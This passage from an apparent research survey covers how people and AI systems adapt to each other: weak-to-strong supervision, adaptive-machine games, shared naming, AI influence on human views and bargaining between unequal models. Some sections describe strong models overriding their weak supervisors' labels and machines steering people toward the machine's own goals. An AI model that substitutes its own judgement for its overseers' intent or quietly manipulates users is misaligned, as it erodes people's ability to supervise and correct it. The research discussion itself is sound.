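
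With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable human, the team cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time with this kind of robot and 46 percent of the time with the literal one. With a very erratic human, the figures were 29 and 24 percent. The human and the robot also need to use the same code. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who asks for an object by pressing a blue or a red button. Blue could mean the blue object or the red one, and either convention works if both parties use it. People and machines that work together repeatedly can sometimes develop such codes themselves.

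### Weak teachers and strong students

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and a model may come to know more about a question than the person judging it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with a small model in the person's place. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gives the ceiling in this formula:

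performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. In the experiments, students nearly always outperformed their teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks, but usually only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, helped a great deal on language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

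What a student learns from a teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose the student can fit only straight lines, and the truth is a straight line. One teacher's labels are all 2 too high, while another's are 2 too high or 2 too low at random. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the student copies the constant error exactly and, with enough examples, averages out the random one. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a general version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The most accurate teacher may therefore be the wrong choice for a particular student, and finding out generally requires some correct labels.

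Burns and colleagues found that larger student language models agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Later methods deliberately select what the student learns from the teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. The student trains only on the labels that pass the filter, then teaches a larger model. Other recent methods, reviewed in *Allspark* (2026), transfer only the change that training made in the teacher, so the student can learn from that improvement without copying the teacher's overall behaviour.

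AI agents have since found much better methods than those of Burns and colleagues. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the task of predicting chat preferences with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days. Their best method also worked on maths and code, but another worked only on maths and failed on code, where the student's own initial judgement was poor. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, they found no significant improvement.

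One of these methods, which recovered 93 percent, shows how little a weak teacher may need to contribute. It first searches the student's internal activity for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The search needs no labels, but it can't determine which end of the direction is "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. Later training gives very little weight to examples where the direction and the teacher's label still disagree.

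Overriding a label is an improvement if the teacher was mistaken about something the student knows, but if the label expresses what the teacher wants, the student is replacing the teacher's goal with its own guess. In these experiments the researchers could tell the difference because they had reference answers. People supervising a system more capable than themselves often wouldn't have such answers. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning protects them only as long as the system treats their choices as evidence about the goal.

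### When teaching turns one-directional

A shared goal isn't enough if the teacher's model of the student is wrong. In one of Omidshafiei and colleagues' tests, the command that moved one agent up moved the other left. With two of the best earlier methods, in which the teacher recommends the command it would use itself, the agents earned no reward. The student followed the advice, but the teacher couldn't adjust it based on the student's results. LeCTR's teachers learned to give commands that suited their partner because they earned a reward only when the partner made progress.

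A penalty for giving advice can also stop one side from teaching. When there was no penalty, both LeCTR agents in the hallway game advised each other. When each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.5, the penalties for two-way advice cancelled out the reward it earned, so one agent did the advising and the other mostly stopped, even though neither was the expert. The burden of teaching may matter more between unequal parties. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* treats teaching as an action whose later benefits must justify explaining something instead of continuing with the task. If one party works much faster than its student, those benefits may rarely be large enough.

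Teaching can become one-directional if the student imitates the teacher without testing what it is taught. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise early in training and then fall as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers. With unlimited examples, a student that only fitted the teacher's labels would become a copy of the teacher.

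Finally, the teacher may want something other than the student's progress. In *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), the teacher chooses the student's tasks and is rewarded more the worse the student does. This can push the student to work on its weaknesses, but a teacher with only that aim would do best by setting impossible tasks, which teach nothing. Less obviously, a teacher that benefits from being needed can keep giving good advice indefinitely, like the LeCTR teachers that received the task's own reward. Each piece of advice looks helpful, and the student discovers what it hasn't learned only when it works without the teacher.

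## Experiments in which people and machines adapt to each other

In most of the teaching experiments, models played the students. The theory of leaders and followers also describes idealized players, and real people may behave differently. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested the theory on people moving a mouse in a game simple enough to solve exactly. A version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

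### A game with an invisible partner

Each participant moved a cursor left or right and watched a black bar on the screen, with the sole instruction to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height depended on the cursor's position, h, which ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right, and on a number m that a machine chose. The person never saw m. The machine could observe h, and it had a cost of its own to minimize:

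person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person's ideal is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the bar disappears. The machine's ideal is for both numbers to be 0. Chasnov and colleagues chose the formulas so that different ways of playing would lead to different places. These are the predicted outcomes, with the costs that follow from the formulas:

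| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine follows | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side's way of responding is best against the other's | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

If m stays fixed, the person does best at h = m/3 − 2/15. If h stays fixed, the machine does best at m = h. Both conditions hold only when h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the machine instead immediately matches every movement of the cursor, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

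Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different way for the machine to adapt and a new group of 20 people recruited online. The screen looked the same in all three.

### A fast machine becomes the follower

In the first experiment, the machine updated its number 60 times a second, each time moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards the person's position. A fraction of 0.003 closes half the gap in about four seconds, and a fraction of 0.3 does so in about a thirtieth of a second. The researchers tried seven fractions, from 0, where the machine stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied the person immediately. Everyone played two 40-second trials at each fraction, in random order. In one of the two, the program swapped left and right so that people couldn't simply remember where to put the cursor.

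At the machine's slowest speed, people's typical positions did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium. At its fastest, they did not differ significantly from the outcome in which the person leads. According to the formulas, this shift cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's cost at 0.020. The theory of learning at two speeds predicts such a gain for the slower side, which here is the person.

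People cannot have been following a gradient that treats the machine's number as fixed, because that method leads to −0.2 at every speed above zero. A simpler method explains the result better. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a person who tries a small step in each direction, lets the machine react to both, and moves in the direction that turned out better. This simulated person also shifts from the Nash equilibrium to the leader's outcome as the machine speeds up. People using this method can lead without seeing what the machine does or knowing its objective.

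The same paper repeated the first experiment in new games where one or both sides controlled two numbers, with 30 people per version. The results followed the same pattern. In one version, the researchers replaced the single measure of cost with a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor. Each dot's shade showed what the person's cost would be at that point if the machine didn't react.

This extra information shifted people's positions towards the Nash equilibrium. At a medium speed, their costs also rose instead of continuing to fall. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the map when they could not easily predict the machine's reactions. The map was always accurate, but it led people to behave like naive learners, who treat the other party as fixed. People who watched only the overall result were better placed to lead.

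### Why one kind of foresight helped the person and another the machine

In the other two experiments, the machine chose a rule for responding to the person, rather than a number. The rule was m = L × h, where the slope L set how strongly the machine reacted to the cursor. The machine started with L = 1, which means copying the person, and revised L after each pair of 20-second trials.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it. It added a small constant to its rule in the second trial of each pair, then compared how far its own number and the person's position had moved. Someone who responds perfectly to a slope of 1 moves 0.2 to the left each time the machine's number rises by 1. The machine then chose the best rule for that response, a slope of about 1.17, and tested the person again.

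In theory, the slope settles at about 1.35, where each side's way of responding is best against the other's. The person's cost then falls from 0.080 to 0.060, while the machine's more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043. Over ten rounds, the machine's slope rose significantly towards the predicted value, but the change in positions was not statistically significant. The machine's estimates of people's responses matched the theory.

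The machine had an accurate model of the person but did worse by using it, because it treated the measured response as one that would not change when the machine changed its rule. A steeper slope gives the person more influence over m. With a slope of 1.35, moving the cursor 0.1 to the right raises m by 0.135. People wanted a higher m, so they had a reason to move further right, away from the machine's ideal.

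In the third experiment, the machine didn't estimate the person's response at all. It tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own cost in the two, and moved the slope in the direction that had lowered that cost. For a given slope, the person's best position is

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

With a slope of 1 this is 0.2, and with a slope of 5/11 it is 0, which is the machine's target for the person. Moving the cursor right from 0 directly raises the bar by 2/15 per unit. It also raises m by L per unit, which lowers the bar by 22/75 × L. With a slope of 5/11, the two effects cancel out. The bar is then shortest at 0, so anyone who tries positions on either side will come back.

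People's positions moved significantly away from 0.2 and towards 0 over ten rounds. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from zero, the lowest possible. Its final slope still differed from 5/11, but a small error in the slope near the ideal raises its cost very little.

In all three experiments, people chose positions close to the best available to them. The second machine predicted the effect of a new rule from people's response to the old one, whereas the third measured the effect of each rule after people had adapted to it, which made it the leader. The third machine reacted instantly within a trial but changed its rule only between trials, and a person had 20 seconds to settle on a best response to each rule. The slow firm that compares its annual accounts leads in the same way.

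The machine did better as leader by committing to a rule than it would have by committing to a fixed number. Its best fixed number would be −0.08. The person would then respond with −0.16, and the costs would be 0.108 for the person and 0.016 for the machine, both higher than under the rule. A player using an extortion strategy also commits to a rule for responding and leaves the other party free to choose its best reply.

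The machine steered the person from 0.2 to 0, which lowered its own cost by 0.020 and raised the person's by 0.016. The person's cost was still below the Nash equilibrium cost of 0.144. Steering left the person worse off than a machine that simply followed would have, but better off than a machine that never moved from −0.2. The person could not compare these alternatives, because the screen didn't show how the bar would have looked with a different machine.

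Chasnov and colleagues point out that people could, in principle, reason at the machine's level too. A person who noticed that the machine was learning between trials could accept a taller bar for a while to teach it a better rule. The machine could then anticipate this, and so on without end. The researchers did not observe such a contest. Participants had little opportunity or reason to start one, because they had about ten minutes, saw neither the machine's number nor its cost, and were told to keep the bar small from moment to moment.

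The results hold for more than one choice of formulas. When the machine in the third experiment started with a slope of 0 instead of 1, it still brought people to its ideal. It also did so for nine ideals, and all three experiments gave similar results with differently shaped cost functions. However, the studies that build on these experiments come from the same laboratory at the University of Washington. The experimenters also told people what to minimize and displayed it as a bar, whereas in most relationships people are less sure of what they want and can't see it on a scale.

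### Steering towards what the person wants

A machine can also vary its rule to find out what the person prefers. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost, h²/2 + m²/2, but showed it only to the person, as the size of a circle. The machine had to find the values of h and m that minimized it by watching the person's movements.

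Its method alternates between two kinds of trial. In one, the machine keeps m at its current guess. The person can't influence m, so they settle on the best position for that m, and the machine adopts this position as its new guess for h. In the other, m moves by the same amount as the cursor. The person can drag m to a better value, but only by moving the cursor away from its own best position. The person stops at a compromise between the two, and the machine uses that stopping point to work out which way to move its guess for m.

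Suppose the machine has already found the best h but guesses that the best m is 0.64, when it is really 0. In the second kind of trial, a person who responds perfectly stops at −0.32, which brings m down to 0.32. The machine takes 0.32 as its new guess, and its next two guesses are 0.16 and 0.08. Its error halves each round, although it never sees the cost and the person never tells it anything.

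Eighty people played this version. The machine started from one of eight wrong guesses, and its guesses quickly approached the best pair of numbers. The method also worked in three versions, each with 20 people, where one or both sides controlled two numbers. Isa and colleagues suggest using it for exoskeletons. These wearable machines help people move but often can't measure how much effort they save the wearer.

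This machine and the one that steered people to its own ideal use much the same technique. Both change how strongly they react, measure how the person adapts, and revise their behaviour between trials. This one ends at the person's ideal and the other at its own because their designers gave them different goals. A person who can see only their own cursor and a changing shape would find it hard to tell the two machines apart.

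Other controllers try to estimate the person's goals directly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people tracked a target with help from such a controller, alternating between a minute of active effort and a minute of passivity. The controller estimated from their movements how much weight they gave to staying on target. Its estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when people were active and dropped rapidly when they were passive. The person's and the controller's strategies both became stable, each suited to what the other was doing.

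### Robots that can wait for people to adapt

A person who shares a task with a robot may need to change their approach because they have underestimated the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models people who adapt only partly. They choose whatever seems best given what they currently believe the robot can do, rather than copying it, and their beliefs change, partly by chance, as they watch it work. The robot can use this model to decide when it is worth acting in a way that reveals its abilities.

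An example with invented numbers shows what the robot has to weigh. Suppose ten steps of a joint task remain. Doing a step the person's way is worth 6 to the team, doing it the robot's way is worth 10, and nothing gets done if they disagree. After each disagreement, the person switches to the robot's way with a fixed probability. The robot can give in immediately, for a total of 60, or hold out:

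| Chance that the person switches after a disagreement | Expected total if the robot gives in | Expected total if it holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 60 | 80 |
| 10 percent | 60 | 35 |

The robot knows the better method, but it should insist on it only with an adaptable person and give in to a stubborn one. When the adaptable person switches to the robot's method, both gain because they share a goal. If that method were better only for the robot's owner, the same calculation would put the burden of adapting on whoever resisted least.

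The robot also has to learn what kind of person it is working with. Disagreeing once teaches it something about the person but wastes a step, and a wasted step matters more when few remain. A longer relationship therefore gives the more capable side a stronger reason to be firm early, much as patience makes it worthwhile to build a reputation.

### Agreeing on names

A robot that knows the better method has a reason to insist on it, but names may not be right or wrong until the two sides agree on them. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, studied how a person and a computer develop a shared set of names when each can see only part of what they are naming.

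The objects were ten images of notched circles that varied in colour, size and notch angle. The person saw them in shades of grey, and so knew their brightness, size and angle. The computer received three numbers describing colour and brightness, but nothing about size or angle. The images came from three overlapping categories that neither side could reliably identify alone. The two took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for each image, and the other side accepted or rejected it. Each participant completed 200 of these exchanges in 20 rounds.

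The experiment tested a rule for accepting names, based on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. The listener has already sorted the image into a private category. It compares how well the proposed name and the name it currently uses fit that category:

chance of accepting = the smaller of 1 and P(category given the proposed name) / P(category given the current name)

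Suppose 80 percent of the objects the listener calls A belong to this category, and 40 percent of those it calls B do. If its current name for the image is A and the speaker proposes B, the listener accepts with probability 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. If its current name is B and the speaker proposes A, it always accepts. The listener therefore sometimes accepts a name that fits worse, which lets it abandon a first impression.

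Repeating this exchange combines the two sides' evidence. If the speaker's evidence favours B by three to one, it proposes B 75 percent of the time, and a listener that accepted every proposal would also use B 75 percent of the time. If the listener's own evidence favours A by two to one, the acceptance rule lowers this to 60 percent. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence would give B the same 60 percent probability, even though neither side has shown the other its evidence. Unlike a compromise on a price, the result depends on how strong each side's evidence is, not on who is more willing to give way.

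Okumura and colleagues recruited 90 people and analysed the data of the 69 who took part properly. They assigned people at random to a computer that used this rule, one that accepted every name the person proposed, or one that rejected them all. In every case, people decided for themselves which of the computer's proposals to accept. The researchers then compared the final names with those that a statistical model would choose if it knew everything both sides had seen. An agreement score of 1 means identical names, and an accuracy score of 0 means no better than chance at recovering the three categories:

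| What the computer did with people's proposals | Computer's agreement | People's agreement | Accuracy of the computer's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the acceptance rule | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Accepted all | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Rejected all | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The computer's agreement was clearly higher when it accepted at least some input than when it rejected everything. But the acceptance rule was not significantly better than accepting everything, and none of the differences on the human side was significant. Whether the rule was significantly more accurate than total rejection depends on how strictly one corrects for the number of comparisons.

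A computer that always gives way may do nearly as well because it still makes proposals. Its partner weighs those proposals against what the partner can see, so information flows in both directions. One side's evidence would be lost entirely only if that side accepted everything and proposed nothing, or if the other side refused to listen.

People's decisions also somewhat matched the rule, without their knowing it. On average, they accepted about 20 percent of the proposals that the rule would almost certainly reject and about 85 percent of those it would certainly accept. These figures rely on Okumura and colleagues' estimates of each person's private categories, but they suggest that people judged names by their own evidence instead of deferring to the computer.

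The shared names improved more than the private categories behind them. The computer's grouping of the images ended up about equally accurate in all three conditions. Two parties can therefore agree on a language while still grouping things differently, so measuring only their words would overstate how far they had converged.

### A simulated partner who adapts

A system called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment also develops a shared code, which it uses to guide an AI agent through a maze. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, placed the agent on an eight-by-eight grid, where it could see only the three-by-three area around it. Its partner saw the whole map and could send short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. The agent succeeded if it reached the goal within 80 steps, and each message carried a small penalty.

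The two sides succeeded in 85.5 percent of episodes when both could learn, compared with 70.3 percent when only the AI agent could. Letting both learn also reduced the average number of steps from 59.7 to 53.8. Li and Song therefore argue that AI developers should stop treating people as fixed and let both sides adapt.

The partner in these experiments was a neural network that represented a person, with some built-in imperfections. For example, it had a 10 percent chance of revising its code after receiving a message, and it garbled 5 percent of its own words. The results show that two adaptable programs can coordinate better than an adaptable one and a fixed one, but not that people would learn the code or want to.

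The two versions also differed in ways besides who could learn. The full system had components that created the code, translated between the two sides' internal representations and offered guidance. The version with one learner had none of these, so they may account for part of the improvement. The most successful of 15 variations on the method reached the goal in 15.6 percent of episodes. Because this is so far below the main result, it is hard to tell from the variations which parts of the system matter.

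The training penalizes either side for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which would protect a weaker party if the penalty could work with people. It can limit the simulated partner because the same program trains both sides. With a real person, the developer could limit only the AI system's behaviour and would have to watch for signs that the person was changing too much. Li and Song acknowledge that deciding how far an AI system should be allowed to shape human thinking is not just a technical question.

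### Learning something true or taking over a bias

Changes in a person's judgement or language may outlast the interaction. Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues (2025) noted in *Human Alignment* that few studies have examined how language models influence people. The size of a change, even a well-documented one, doesn't show whether the person has learned something or merely picked up the machine's habits.

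Suppose 100 people mark a borderline essay, and 60 would pass it while 40 would fail it. A model trained to give the most common verdict passes it every time. If 30 percent of the 40 who disagree with the model then change their minds, 72 people will pass the essay. If the developer retrains the model on these new verdicts and 30 percent of the remaining 28 change their minds, the number rises to about 80.

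The group has become more accurate if the essay deserves to pass, but otherwise a modest bias has grown into a large one. Either way, nobody has gained new information about the essay, because the model's confidence came from the people it is now influencing. Each person may still think an independent source has confirmed the majority's view.

Researchers can tell learning from bias by giving people a task whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, successive generations of people solved a problem for rewards, and later players learned from earlier ones. In some populations, the first generation to learn from others had machine players to learn from. The other populations consisted only of people.

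In every later generation, people in the populations with machines matched the machine's moves more often than people in the all-human populations did. The odds of a matching move were about 3.1 times as high in the generation that learned from machines directly, and still 1.9 times as high three generations later. If half the moves in the all-human populations had matched, 76 and then 65 percent would have matched in the populations with machines. The rewards followed a similar pattern, so people gained by playing more like the machine.

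One participant in an all-human population discovered the best strategy independently, and the moves of that person and later participants also resembled the machine's more closely. People can therefore come to resemble a machine without being influenced by it, because both have found the same good solution, and some of the similarity between people and machines in everyday life might have arisen this way.

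The experiment with moving dots could measure whether people were right to follow their adviser. The evidence on language is harder to interpret because most of it has no such test, since speakers who say "delve" more often haven't learned a fact that can be checked.

Even good advice can do harm if people receive it repeatedly. Moghaddam and Alipour review evidence that exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made a person's contribution useful. This matters when someone combines the person's estimate with the machine's. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates halves the error variance. If their errors come to have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 10 percent, even if each is as accurate as before.

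The way a machine expresses itself can also make people adapt to it too much. According to the studies in the review, language models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, and are very overconfident when they state how sure they are. This makes people rely on them more and make more errors. Explanations don't necessarily help, since they tend to increase how often people accept advice more than they improve the joint result. Designs that make people stop and think reduce over-reliance, but people like them less.

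The review also describes a case in which an AI mediator and a group influenced each other. The mediator drafted a statement for the group to agree on, then revised it over several rounds in response to the members' changing views. It did better than human mediators. Still, measuring how much the members' views changed wouldn't show whether the mediator had helped them understand one another or had talked them into accepting its own draft.

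Such studies are rare, and most of the works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed cover only a single episode. The experiments with the black bar took less than 15 minutes, and the naming game took at most two hours. People who use the same AI system for years may lose skills, learn to resist bad advice or forget that they ever did things differently, and none of this would appear in one session. Moghaddam and Alipour propose following the same partners through repeated episodes and comparing their joint performance each time with that of the better partner alone.

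## Bargaining experiments with AI systems of different strength

In many of those experiments, the person and the machine wanted much the same thing. In haggling over a price, by contrast, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, so the terms show fairly directly who gave way. Researchers have recently had language models bargain with one another, and people bargain with machines. In the experiments between models, the stronger party is the one whose agent runs on the more capable model. It might do better because it is more patient, works out what the other side would accept, or just makes fewer mistakes.

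### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let the company's AI model, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each person then got an agent with these instructions and $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office's messaging system, without consulting anyone, and one agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had.

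The market ran in four parallel versions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Nobody learned about this difference until after a final survey. People exchanged real goods based on only one version, an all-Opus market that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

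In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller also received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. Together they imply that an item cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, the same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

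The agents chose whom to deal with, so some of this advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

People with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that a deal was fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This is compatible with no preference, but even if 65 percent of people preferred the stronger agent's results, a test with only 28 people would detect it less than a third of the time. The markets also differed in which items were sold, and getting the right item may matter more to people than saving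 two or three dollars.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either.

Instructions seem to matter more in some other settings. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) summarizes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share.

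The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and they traded mostly inexpensive things with colleagues. One of them asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler. Firms with more at stake may give their agents very different goals. The size of the price gap also reflects the two 2025 models used, and more capable ones have appeared since.

### Unequal models in a supply chain

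Liang and Xu, whose experiments showed how strongly stated patience affects the division of gains, also paired models of different strength. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they don't agree.

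These are the average profits, before any discount for delay, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini filled the two roles. Each row covers 240 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal:

| Seller | Buyer | Rounds | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | $777 | $655 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 2.46 | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 2.03 | $680 | $824 |
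| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | $926 | $607 |

The stronger model does better in either role. When GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5-mini as the seller facing a GPT-5-mini buyer, total profit rises by about $61 because the two sides agree on a more suitable quantity. But the seller's profit rises by $154, so the buyer's falls by $93. When GPT-5.2 takes over as the buyer instead, total profit also rises and the GPT-5-mini seller earns less.

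Liang and Xu attribute this advantage largely to holding out longer, but that can explain at most part of it. When the two models negotiated with each other, reaching a deal took 0.43 more rounds with GPT-5.2 as the seller than with GPT-5-mini as the seller, but the buyer also differed in that comparison. Against the same GPT-5-mini buyer, the two sellers took almost the same time (2.46 and 2.43 rounds), and GPT-5.2 earned far more. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got a better deal than GPT-5-mini from the same seller and got it sooner.

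Capability was a poorer guide when the models came from different companies. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, each the leading model from its company in the study:

| Seller | Buyer | Rounds | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 3.80 | $711 | $845 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 2.79 | $843 | $691 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 4.13 | $616 | $918 |
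| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 2.24 | $467 | $972 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 4.70 | $587 | $957 |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 2.35 | $315 | $1,158 |

When each of these models bargained with a copy of itself, the pair secured at least 98 percent of the available profit, so all three were good at finding an efficient contract. They differed in how they divided the profit. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the gains, GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max, as a seller, mostly added a margin to its costs. Holding out didn't reliably increase a model's profit. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro bargained with each other, GPT-5.2 took a full round longer as the seller than Gemini-3-Pro did and earned $132 less.

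So differences in bargaining style can matter about as much as the capability gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The experiment doesn't show whether a good style would still help against a far more capable opponent, because these three models were broadly similar in strength.

The less patient side also got more than theory predicts. When buyers had a discount factor of 0.4 and sellers 0.9, the buyers' equilibrium share of the gains was about 13 percent, but they averaged 40 percent. With the discount factors reversed, the sellers' equilibrium share was about 9 percent, but they averaged 29 percent. These averages cover nine models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, and all nine divided the gains more evenly than predicted.

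An owner can also give an agent more patience than the owner has. Liang and Xu calculated what sellers with a true discount factor of 0.7 would earn if they instructed their agents to use a different factor. With seven of the nine models, sellers earned the most by setting it to 0.9. For buyers, the best setting varied by model. An impatient party could use this as an easy form of commitment, but in the experiment both agents took the stated figures as true. In a real market, the other side might not believe them, or might exaggerate its own patience too.

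### Size, role and budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. In a test of six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models tended to get better prices whether buying or selling.

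The seller's model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Zhu and colleagues also compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers in the study. Against DeepSeek-R1, the weaker models received 7 to 14 percent less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself, but paid only 1 to 2 percent more as buyers. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties dominate these percentages.

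In Project Deal, by contrast, using a weaker agent cost buyers and sellers about the same amount. In the other experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled only about 6 percent below the retail price. This may explain the difference, because a weak buyer had little discount to lose while a weak seller could give away far more.

Buyers with more money got smaller discounts. Average discounts varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Some of this may be automatic, since a buyer with very little to spend can't accept a small discount. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, although they were instructed to get the lowest one. Many revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. An owner could avoid this by giving the agent a lower limit, much as Schelling's purchasing agent benefits from having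 no authority to pay more.

### Patience, inference or error

The weakest models' worst results came from mistakes. When Liang and Xu's models bargained with copies of themselves, 19 percent of the deals made by the three least capable models lost money for one side, while none of those made by the three leading models did. Nearly all the losses involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, older models that do not reason at length before they answer. One buyer proposed paying $2,400 for goods on which it could expect to earn about $2,161, and described this as leaving a small profit.

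That buyer would have done better to walk away. A disagreement point protects a party only if it can tell when an offer is worse than no deal. A simple program that checks the profit before the agent accepts an offer would catch such mistakes. But it wouldn't close the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, because GPT-5-mini accepted no losing contracts in these tests.

Even if a more capable model is also better at inferring the other side's limit, knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave some agents information about their partners' preferences. The agents understood it accurately and considered it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably improve their results. The informed side often gave more away without getting enough in return. Requiring agents to state what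 they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

An agent can profit from inferring what other players value if it acts on those inferences systematically. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built statistical program in the same game, in which groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. The statistical program, which the researchers call a Bayesian agent, ruled out possible values whenever another player accepted or refused a trade. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself.

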